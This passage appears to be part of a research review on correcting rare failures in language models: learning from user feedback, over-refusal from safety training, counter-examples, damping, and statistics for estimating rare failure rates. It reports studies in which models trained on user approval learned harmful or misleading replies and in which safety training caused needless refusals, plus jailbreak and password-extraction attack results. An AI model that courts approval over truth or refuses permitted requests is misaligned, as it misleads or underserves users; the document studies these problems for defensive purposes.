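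The harmful behaviours also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), used similar therapy, advice and political settings, with both gameable and cautious users. It reports that safety training can increase or reduce the harm that emerges, depending on how researchers design the environment. Developers should not assume that earlier safety training will protect a model from bad feedback.

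All of this evidence comes from simulated people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their settings are unrealistic and say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. They also cite a concurrent study in which models trained on evaluators' approval misled real people in less serious tasks. The higher rate of thumbs-up in potentially harmful Claude conversations suggests that some real users reward such replies, but it doesn't show that a model has learned to single out those users.

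### When a user's verdict is worth learning from

A user's satisfaction is better evidence when the user can check the result. Kongsilp (2026) studied this in *Learning through Discernment*, using very small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) that worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study covers 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. In a simulated online shop, models that learned from the true outcome raised their score from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and kept it there. Models that judged their own work improved at first and then declined. Five models that judged themselves for a simulated year, while also receiving the user's comments, ended with an average score of 5.

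Kongsilp also built a separate model to judge the user's reaction. One version treated politeness as approval, recording a perfect result when a shopper left empty-handed but thanked the assistant warmly for trying. In three of five runs, the assistant trained on one to three such attempts on the first night, and its performance fell almost to zero and never recovered. Kongsilp then tried a form of damping, weighting every attempt equally and waiting for five to accumulate before training. Two of five runs still collapsed, which is not a clear improvement given so few runs, and damping did not remove the wrong labels.

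The next version first checked whether each reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if it wasn't. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and messages from users who gave up as success, down from 15.8% for the previous version. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 achieved with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single misclassified reaction.

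By day 60, the four good runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failed attempts. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 in the runs that used true outcomes. This scarcity may explain the decline, but in an earlier experiment runs with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and proposes limiting a run with true outcomes to two lessons a day, since a decline in that run too would show that scarcity was the cause.

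Wrong lessons did the most damage at the start. Of the 20 shop runs that learned from reactions, seven trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended close to zero. A run had at most six lessons that night, so one mistake could dominate the training. This supports reducing the influence of the first few pieces of feedback on a new kind of case, or having a person check them. However, the models in the shop learned little more than to complete a purchase, and the ones that collapsed had stopped buying. A large model learning to respond to a delusion may react differently to one bad example.

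Kongsilp's second test was a customer-service simulation in which customers could not see whether the agent had really changed their booking or order, so they often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Training on customers' reactions lowered the larger model's success rate from 23% to 4% over 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, so bad feedback explains only part of the decline. The two kinds of training differed most clearly on airline tasks, where models trained on true outcomes finished with a 35% success rate and those trained on reactions with 2%, in three runs of each.

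Before any training, the reader had recorded approval after 30% of failed airline tasks but only 6% of successful ones. If the model succeeds on a quarter of such tasks, the share of approvals that follow a success is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 6\%}{0.25 \times 6\% + 0.75 \times 30\%} \approx 6\%$$

so an approving customer was actually a sign of failure. Some airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request, which may be part of the reason, and it would fit the low scores that Meta's heart predictor gave to correct refusals. On retail tasks, approval followed 50% of successes and 6% of failures, so there it was informative. A developer who pooled the two would have trained on a mixture of useful and misleading labels.

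### Using the feedback without chasing it

User feedback helped when users could see whether an answer had worked and said so clearly, and when developers trained mainly on another signal. When Meta used the lower weight on hearts, they rose by nearly 10% and helpfulness fell only slightly. The shop models improved after training on a few clear verdicts. Written complaints can be even more useful because, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found, they may describe an error that a judge model misses.

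A programmer whose code crashes can give a reliable thumbs-down straight away, but someone who stops taking medication on a chatbot's advice may feel fine for weeks, so their thumbs-up is poor evidence that the advice was safe. For rare and serious failures, developers can use complaints to choose conversations for experts to read, and base the reward on the experts' judgements. They should also have experts read some conversations that users liked.

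A company could test how much visible results matter with real users and harmless tasks. It would ask volunteers to rate answers to programming questions, and show a random half of the volunteers how the code performed on tests before they rated it. It could then train copies of a model on each set of ratings, giving the ratings weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 as in Meta's trial, and add a copy that used the ratings only to rank candidate answers. The company would use tests that no rater had seen to measure whether the code had improved, and questions containing false claims to measure whether the model had become more agreeable.

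If only the copies trained on uninformed ratings got worse, developers could safely use feedback on tasks with visible results. If training on informed ratings also made the model more agreeable, optimising for approval would itself be the problem, and developers could use the ranking copy to check whether using the ratings less aggressively avoids it.

The company would also have to report results separately for users who had often approved of faulty code. Detecting a rise in failures from 10% to 20% among them takes about 200 of their conversations per copy, or 10,000 conversations per copy across all users if they make up 2% of users. For people in a mental-health crisis, who send one message in 10,000, the same comparison would take two million messages per copy and could harm them. Clinicians could instead grade each copy's answers to recorded or invented messages, so that no user in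 crisis would receive those answers. For ordinary personal advice, researchers could ask users to rate the same answer again a month later, once they have seen how the advice turned out.

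## How far a correction from a few examples spreads

Suppose clinicians confirm that a model gave bad answers to ten messages from people in crisis, and they write a better answer to each. Training on these examples will help almost nobody if it changes only those ten answers. The developer wants the correction to spread to thousands of similar messages that no clinician has read, but not to harmless messages that resemble them. The more it spreads to harmless messages, the stronger the case for weakening it.

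Most of the evidence comes from training models to refuse harmful requests, because refusals are easy to count. Over-refusal is therefore the side effect researchers have measured most often.

### Why training on one prompt changes other answers

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace over-refusal to the parameters that a model shares across all prompts. When a training step teaches the model to give response $y$ to prompt $x$, the log-probabilities of its responses to another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

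$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $G$ is the gap between the model's current probabilities and the training target, which shrinks as the model learns the response. $K$ measures how similar the two prompts are for this network, and is large when the same parameter changes would move the responses to both. $A$ converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. So the effect on $x'$ is roughly proportional to its similarity to $x$. Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first token of a response, which often determines whether the model refuses.

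They estimated this similarity for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process, and 25 ordinary prompts. Harmful prompts and look-alikes were very similar by this measure, and that barely changed during training. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to refuse without teaching it to tell harmful prompts from look-alikes.

The researchers also tracked how likely a small model was to refuse three prompts while they trained it to refuse harmful requests. The prompts asked about "terminating people I don't like", eliminating jobs at a company, and how hurricanes form. The probability of refusal rose for all three, and even the hurricane question reached about 10% for part of the training.

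A simplified calculation makes the consequences for damping clearer. Suppose the model starts out refusing 5% of the time on each of three prompts, and training raises the log-odds of refusing the harmful one by 5. If similarities stay fixed, a look-alike with a similarity of 0.8 gets 80% of that increase, and an ordinary prompt with a similarity of 0.2 gets 20%. The developer could halve the correction, or could add a counter-example, which teaches the model to answer the look-alike normally:

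| Prompt | Refused before training | Full correction | Half correction | Full correction with counter-example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5% | 89% | 39% | 89% |
| Look-alike | 5% | 74% | 28% | 5% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 13% | 8% | 8% |

Damping weakens the correction everywhere, whereas the counter-example limits where it applies. With the correction damped to half strength, the model still answers the harmful prompt 61% of the time and refuses the look-alike more than five times as often as before.

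However, the counter-example also works against the correction, because teaching the model to answer the look-alike makes it more willing to answer the harmful prompt. Let $s$ be the similarity of the two prompts, $a$ the strength of training on the harmful one and $c$ the strength of training on the look-alike. To raise the log-odds of refusing the harmful prompt by $\Delta$ and leave the look-alike unchanged, training must satisfy

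$$a - sc = \Delta, \qquad sa - c = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = \frac{\Delta}{1-s^2}$$

At a similarity of 0.8, the developer has to train on the harmful prompt 2.8 times as strongly as without the counter-example, and at 0.95, about 10 times as strongly. Counter-examples should therefore work best when the model already distinguishes the two kinds of prompt to some extent.

### How many examples a model needs

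Research on this question goes back to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues. Lu and colleagues report that when refusals of harmful requests made up about 5% of the study's training examples, this was often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of such requests. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* that the study also found that over-refusal increased when the safety data exceeded 2,000 examples.

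Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested smaller amounts. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary examples and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples from the earlier study. In one version, they picked the safety examples at random. In another, they used only refusals of harmful requests and spread them evenly over different kinds of harm. An automatic scorer rated the harmfulness of the trained models' answers from 0 to 4, and a separate test measured how often attacks on the models succeeded:

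| Safety examples added | Harm score, random examples | Harm score, chosen examples | Successful attacks, random | Successful attacks, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 51% | 47% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 39% | 31% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27% | 20% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14% | 12% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 9% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7% | 6% |

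Fifty examples achieved little, but 250 removed most of the harm. Doubling the number from 500 to 1,000 then made only a small difference, while the model refused more and more harmless prompts. A developer who keeps adding refusals therefore reaches a point where the side effects grow faster than the benefits. Choosing the examples carefully helped most when there were few of them. At 150, the chosen examples worked about as well as 205 random ones would have, judging by the trend in the table. (The abstract describes a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% additional data, but this appears to refer to 100 examples added to 20,000, which is 0.5%.)

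The harm scores cover 14 kinds of harm, so 150 evenly spread examples is about 11 for each, close to the number a developer might have for a rare failure. But all 14 kinds call for the same response, so refusals of theft probably help the model learn to refuse fraud. A model trained on 11 examples of a failure that needs its own kind of response would not have that help.

Li and colleagues' comparisons also suggest that the benefits of adding examples level off. A model based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 2,400 randomly chosen examples from a safety collection called TRIDENT-Core responded safely to 96.9% of harmful prompts and answered 52.2% of look-alikes. Training on the whole collection of about 26,000 examples gave 97.5% and 49.3%.

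What each example contains can matter more than the number of examples. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) started with about 41,000 harmful requests and had a reasoning model work out a response to each from a written safety policy. A judge model scored the results, and the researchers kept 1,000 of the best. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on these 1,000 examples gave safe responses 93% of the time, compared with 71% for the same model trained on 40,000 examples from an older collection. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the examples, the rate fell to 79%. Ordinary chat models, though, did slightly better when trained on the answers alone. A clinician who corrects ten answers from a reasoning model should therefore probably explain each correction, so that the developer can include the reasons in training.

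### Limiting a correction with counter-examples

Wang and colleagues' models also refused many harmless prompts. To correct this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 1,000 harmful requests as a harmless one with a similar structure. They kept 915 of these and trained on them alongside the original examples. Three other studies also measured the effect of adding look-alikes. They used different tests, so the changes within each row are more informative than comparisons between rows:

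| Study | Look-alikes in training | Harmless prompts answered, without and with look-alikes | Safe responses to harmful prompts, without and with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 915 | 68.9% → 78.1% | 94.0% → 90.3% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 200 | 36.0% → 82.0% | 91.2% → 86.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 1,200 | 43.5% → 72.3% | 97.9% → 95.6% |
| Lu and colleagues | 250 | 77% → 79% | 87% → 88% |

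*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest improvement, from training models to break off and refuse at any point in an answer. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut the average success rate of six kinds of attack from 71% to 9%, but the model refused 64% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, up from 19% with ordinary safety training. Adding 200 such harmless prompts to the training data reduced these refusals to 18% and raised the attack success rate only to 13%. The added prompts and the harmless test prompts both came from the XSTest collection, so the improvement might be smaller on other kinds of harmless look-alikes.

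Li and colleagues' result is the best evidence that a model needs both refusals and look-alikes, because they varied the mixture while keeping the total at 2,400 examples. A model trained only on refusals answered fewer than half of the harmless prompts. A model trained only on look-alikes answered 82% of them, but only 73% of its responses to harmful prompts were safe. A model trained on an even mixture did nearly as well on harmful prompts as the one trained only on refusals, and much better on harmless ones.

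In Lu and colleagues' experiments, adding look-alikes to the training data had little effect. The table's figures are averages over three models and four test collections that the researchers had not used in training, and most of the small gain came from one model on one collection. Even on XSTest, which supplied the look-alikes, the share of prompts answered rose by only 2 to 8 points. These models had at most 8 billion parameters and refused fewer harmless prompts to begin with, which may partly explain why the results differ from Yuan and colleagues'.

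Lu and colleagues got better results when they used the same look-alikes in a training stage before the usual safety training. This stage pushes the network's internal representations of harmful prompts and look-alikes apart, which lowers the similarity $K$. The three models then answered 89% of harmless prompts in the four unseen collections, and 89% of their responses to harmful prompts were safe. Answer quality fell somewhat. For the two larger models, a judge model chose the new answers over those from ordinary safety training only 46% of the time.

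Adding harmless look-alikes can also make a model less safe. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, needless refusals fell by 9.2 percentage points, but unsafe responses rose by 3.7 points. If a service received 10,000 look-alikes and 1,000 harmful requests, the same changes would prevent 920 needless refusals and cause 37 more unsafe responses, or about one for every 25 refusals prevented. Adding the look-alikes would then be worthwhile only if an unsafe response were less than 25 times as bad as a needless refusal. That may be the case if the unsafe response is a rude joke, but hardly if it is advice that could kill someone.

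### Writing counter-examples for a rare failure

A developer who has one confirmed complaint can write counter-examples, where the correction should not apply, without waiting for more feedback. If the model encouraged a user to stop taking prescribed medication, the correction should cover other drugs and other ways of asking. Counter-examples could include a user whose doctor has told them to finish a course of antibiotics on Friday, and one who wants to stop taking vitamin C. Someone with medical training would need to check them, since a wrong counter-example would teach the model to repeat the failure.

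Models can produce many more harmless prompts that look suspicious. In Li and colleagues' procedure, one model rewrites a harmless prompt to look more suspicious until a safety classifier flags it, and a judge model then checks that it is still harmless. A professional reviewer approved 91% of a sample of 200 prompts. The other 9% were harmful or too obviously harmless to be useful. For a severe failure, the developer should have people remove any harmful prompts before training.

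A good counter-example does not always have to do everything the user asks. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents about 15,000 training examples for ambiguous prompts. The responses identify the safe and unsafe readings of the prompt, answer the safe one in full and explain the risk in the other. This format would suit many questions about medication, where a flat refusal leaves the user without help and a direct answer could be dangerous.

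Zhang and colleagues also tested 29 models available in early 2025 on 1,100 such prompts. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 88%. The researchers had kept only prompts that at least one model refused during development, so these figures are weak evidence of how often models refuse everyday requests. But they show that extensive safety training at large companies had not prevented over-refusal.

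### Side effects that differ between training runs

A developer can write counter-examples only for side effects they expect. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied a side effect that would be easy to overlook. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic puzzles that required combining four numbers to reach a target. The reward depended only on whether the model solved the puzzle, not on whether it admitted failure. Before this training, the model admitted failure in 68% of the cases where its solution was wrong.

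The researchers repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds. The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the rate at which they admitted failure ranged from 26% to 90%. That rate averaged 63%, close to where it started, and half the runs ended above the starting rate and half below. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the training had little effect on honesty about failures.

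Even tiny differences could produce large changes. When Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data fixed and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, admission rates ranged from 19% to 85%. They also saved one model halfway through training and continued training from that point ten times with different random samples. The ten admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%, although this was the widest spread in eight such tests. Other model families, including Gemma and Phi, varied much less.

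In another experiment, counter-examples made a trained behaviour reproducible. The researchers first taught the model the phrase "Thanks for the question" without tying it to any feature of the prompt. After further training, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. They then added one of two markers to each prompt and taught the model to use the phrase with one marker and omit it with the other. At the end of training, 19 of 20 runs followed this rule perfectly. The phrase is trivial and the markers are unmistakable, but the result suggests that pairing examples of when to do something with examples of when not to is useful for more than refusals.

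Feng and colleagues also tested a selective form of damping, adding a KL penalty only to well-formed responses that failed to solve the puzzle. This discouraged the model from changing how it behaved when it was wrong. Across 20 runs, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points, but the share of puzzles solved also fell by about 6 points. Part of the improvement came from slower learning, since the unpenalised runs had a standard deviation of 13.9 points when they had reached the same puzzle-solving ability as the penalised runs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the standard deviation from 28 to 9 points, and the model solved slightly more puzzles.

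These results show that counter-examples cannot fully replace damping, which can preserve good behaviour that nobody thought to include in the training data. Damping does this only if the starting model already behaves well, because a penalty that holds a model close to its starting behaviour would also preserve a rare failure.

The variation also makes it hard to measure a correction's effect. Suppose a developer trains one model with a correction and one without. If the admission rate varies as much as it did in the small model, the two models' rates could easily differ by 25 points by chance. With ten runs of each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 17 points, or 8 points with the selective penalty. Few companies can afford to train a large model twenty times, but they can repeat a short fine-tuning stage.

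### Rare failures other than harmful requests

Refusals are unusually simple to teach because they often begin with the same few words, and the same refusal can answer thousands of different requests. A good reply to someone who believes their neighbours are spying on them has to respond to what that person said, show concern and avoid confirming the belief. Lu and colleagues' account should still apply in principle, because every update changes shared parameters, but their measurements of the first token are weak evidence of how such a reply would spread.

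These studies also used more examples than a developer will usually have for a rare failure. Pham and colleagues' smallest set had 50 safety examples and barely helped, and the studies of look-alikes used at least 100. Chen and colleagues' automated agents corrected other failures, including sycophancy, but typically with 300 to 2,800 examples and a benchmark to guide them. Researchers could fill this gap by correcting a model's tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, using 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 examples from a single topic. They would train several copies of the model on each number of examples, with and without counter-examples in which the user is right, and test them on true and false beliefs about other topics. They could also reverse some of the labels, since a mistaken complaint should spread by the same mechanism as a valid one.

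Rare outputs need a different kind of counter-example. If a model swears once in 100,000 answers to everyday questions, no type of prompt separates the failures from the good answers, so the training examples have to contrast responses instead. One preference pair could reject an answer that contains an unprompted obscenity. In another, the user could ask for an exact quotation from a novel, and the preferred response would be the accurate quotation, swearing included, rather than a censored one. Without the second pair, the model might learn to avoid obscenities even when the user needs them.

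## Whether anyone can tell that a rare failure remains

A developer who has trained a model on corrections and counter-examples has to decide when to stop. Stopping too early leaves the failure in place, and the harm grows until someone notices. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and a damped correction cuts a failure from 1 in 100,000 conversations to 1 in 200,000. That leaves 50 failures a day, which adds up to 350 if the developer notices after a week and about 18,000 if it takes a year. Training for too long is also harmful, because it can increase over-refusal. Damping is much safer if the developer can measure how often the failure still occurs.

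### What a clean test rules out

The simplest check is to run the model on many prompts and count the failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. A clean result rules out, at 95% confidence, every rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

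After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce about 10,000 failures.

Some published safety tests are about this size. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no instance of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a rate of up to 0.11%. The paper also cites a test in which OpenAI's deception monitor flagged 0.17% of answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts. About 170 flags are plenty for estimating a rate of that size, but a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers would appear only once in the same test, on average.

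The rule also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$. If one message in 10,000 comes from a person in crisis, a random sample of 3,000 messages has a 74% chance of containing none.

A developer who treats a clean test as proof of success may therefore stop training too early. But continuing to train until the upper limit on the failure rate is low enough may mean training for too long, because after a clean test only more tests can lower that limit.

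### Telling a weak correction from a strong one

Comparing a model before and after a correction takes many more tests. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two failure rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the developer must test each model about this many times:

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the formula gives about 47,000 tests of each model. The developer would then expect about 47 failures before the correction and 24 after it. The number of tests grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure:

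| Failure rate before correction | Failure-free tests that rule out this rate | Tests of each model to detect a fall by half | Tests of each model to detect a fall to one-tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4,700 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 47,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 470,000 | 110,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4.7 million | 1.1 million |

Damping therefore makes a correction harder to verify. Detecting a correction that removes half of the failures takes more than four times as many tests as detecting one that removes nine-tenths. False flags raise the number further. If a judge model wrongly flags 1% of good answers and nobody rechecks the flags, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 takes about 680,000 tests of each model.

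These numbers are daunting for rare outputs, but much less so for rare prompts that a developer can collect. If a model mishandles 10% of crisis messages and a correction reduces that to 5%, testing the original and corrected models on about 430 such messages each is enough to detect the change.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that draws out a failure once in 10,000 answers will almost certainly pass a single test. But a developer who can measure that probability has a warning that other prompts may be riskier. Jones and colleagues measure these probabilities on a small set of test prompts and use them to forecast the highest one in a much larger set.

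They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with the risk. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Among the riskiest prompts, they assume that

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

with $a$ negative, and they fit this line to the ten highest scores. The score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds has $S = 1/n$. Solving for it and converting back to a probability gives the forecast:

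$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

(The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign before $b$, which does not follow from the line above it.)

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent in the power of ten has shrunk to two-thirds of its size, from −6 to −4. If the trend continues, the exponent will be about −2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and −1.8 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would cause a failure in about one answer in 60, even though no prompt in the test came close to that rate.

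Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000, based on samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts missed badly. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

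In most of these tests, a failure meant producing one particular sentence, and the researchers could calculate its probability without generating any answers, but dangerous advice can take thousands of forms. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they generated 100 to 500 answers to each prompt and searched them for a keyword. Three-quarters of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted when the riskiest prompt's probability of failure would exceed 50%. However, 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts is 100,000 answers, so much of the saving disappears. Jones and colleagues suggest generating fewer answers to prompts that are unlikely to be among the ten riskiest.

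The forecast also requires test prompts drawn from the same population as the prompts users will send. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how the forecast can be too high or too low. With only ten scores, sampling noise tends to make it too high, which could lead a developer to keep correcting for too long. But if the test set lacks a rare and risky kind of prompt, the forecast can be far too low. If 1 in 10,000 messages is a crisis message, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million messages would contain about 100. A forecast from a sample with none would describe only the ordinary prompts, and the developer would stop correcting too early.

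Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic from the WildChat collection and measured how likely each was to make a model begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated this probability for the riskiest prompt in all 11 models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecasting formula will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, and train the model to reduce the error:

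$$L = \sum_j w_j\big(\hat Q_j - Y_j\big)^2$$

Here $Y_j$ is the $j$-th highest score in the large set, $\hat Q_j$ is its forecast, and the weights $w_j$ make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. If a forecast is too low, training could raise the risk on the test prompts until the forecast matches the worst case. To discourage this, the researchers let each score influence training only when doing so would lower that score. In a run without this safeguard and with a fixed split of the prompts, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Even with the safeguard, an update that lowers the risk on one prompt can raise it on another, so the researchers also measured the risk separately.

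In one experiment, a password game, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, was told never to reveal a secret password. The strongest attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords held out of training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Directly training the model to resist the attacks, or adjusting the forecasts afterwards, cut it by a factor of less than 6. The method also lowered the worst prompt's probability of success about as much as direct training did.

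The advantage was less clear in a gridworld, a simple simulated maze where an agent had to avoid traps. The method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for a higher reward cut it by a factor of 15. The method did better only when the researchers also adjusted the forecasts afterwards, with a factor of 52 compared with 26 for ordinary training.

This training drastically changes the model's riskiest behaviour, which may be unwelcome if the damping was meant to avoid side effects. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried a gentler version that limits how far the scores can move. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the WildChat prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts held out from training. A 3.2-fold cut in squared error means that the typical error fell by less than half. Their first attempts on WildChat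 used the stronger version and made the models' replies collapse.

The developer still has to supply the rare kind of prompt during training. A forecast trained on known attacks could miss a new kind and end the correction too early. Training against a risk score can also make the score less reliable, since a model might avoid revealing the password in its first word but reveal it later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked longer answers from a model with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 answers, and the trained model leaked it in none. By the rule of three, the trained model's true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.04%.

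### Estimating probabilities too small to count

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, described a related problem, low-probability estimation. They asked how often a very small language model would choose a particular token when given random prompts. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could then use only about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of the failures.

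One group of methods searches for prompts that make the token more likely, then corrects for the search with importance weights. The other group extrapolates from the model's internal activations. The best of these methods splits each prompt's activations into two parts and recombines the parts across prompts, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works if the two parts vary independently. Both groups outperformed random sampling, and the search methods did best.

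Wu and Hilton also point out that a developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure. With the search methods, this amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate comes from examples of the failure. Extrapolation could allow training to reduce the failure without anyone finding an example. This would help when the failure never occurs during ordinary training, but Wu and Hilton did not test it.

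Which method is best depends on the cost of each kind of error, as Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, demonstrate. The search methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which would lead a developer to stop too early. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which would lead a developer to stop too late. To compare such errors, Parulekar and Liu score an estimate $p$ of a true probability $q$ by

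$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ controls how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate get the same penalty at $\alpha = 1.5$. At $\alpha = 2$, the underestimate's penalty is 4.8 times the overestimate's. The score is "proper", meaning that no one can improve their expected score by misreporting their estimate.

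Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator that reaches a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the token, copies them and varies the copies. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method had the lowest error in two of three models and nearly tied for the lowest in the third. When underestimates counted more, the recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate. By the rule given earlier for weighing these errors, a developer dealing with a life-threatening failure would usually prefer an overestimate.

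None of this transfers easily to chatbots. Wu and Hilton's methods need a precise mathematical description of the prompts, and nobody can write one for what users will ask. Both studies used prompts made of independently drawn tokens, such as random fragments of Python code. They also tested single-token outputs from models with one to four layers, while a dangerous answer to a user in crisis may run to several paragraphs.

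### Following the answers most likely to go wrong

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) studies longer answers. Its method generates many answers to one prompt in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished ones. It then copies answers in small groups that might lead to a failure and drops some of those in large groups. Each answer has a weight, and copying or dropping answers doesn't change a group's total weight.

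Suppose a model begins 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them start in a worrying way. The method could turn those ten into 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.01, and cut the other 990 to 500. If five of the copies end in a failure, the estimated failure rate is

$$5 \times \frac{0.01}{500} = 0.0001$$

Sampling 1,000 answers directly would find such a failure only about one time in ten. The estimate is right on average no matter how the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it vary more from run to run.

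The gains were modest for the rarest failure they reported in detail, a toxic continuation of a children's story. The best version needed about half as many answers as direct sampling would for the same precision. Two poorer ways of grouping the answers were less efficient than direct sampling. Even for the best version, the spread between runs was larger than the estimate. Because the estimate cannot fall below zero, this much variation probably makes it too low in most runs and far too high in a few, so a developer who relied on one run would often stop too early. The comparison is also inexact because the reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000 came from only 13 failures in about a million direct answers, and is compatible with a true rate from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000.

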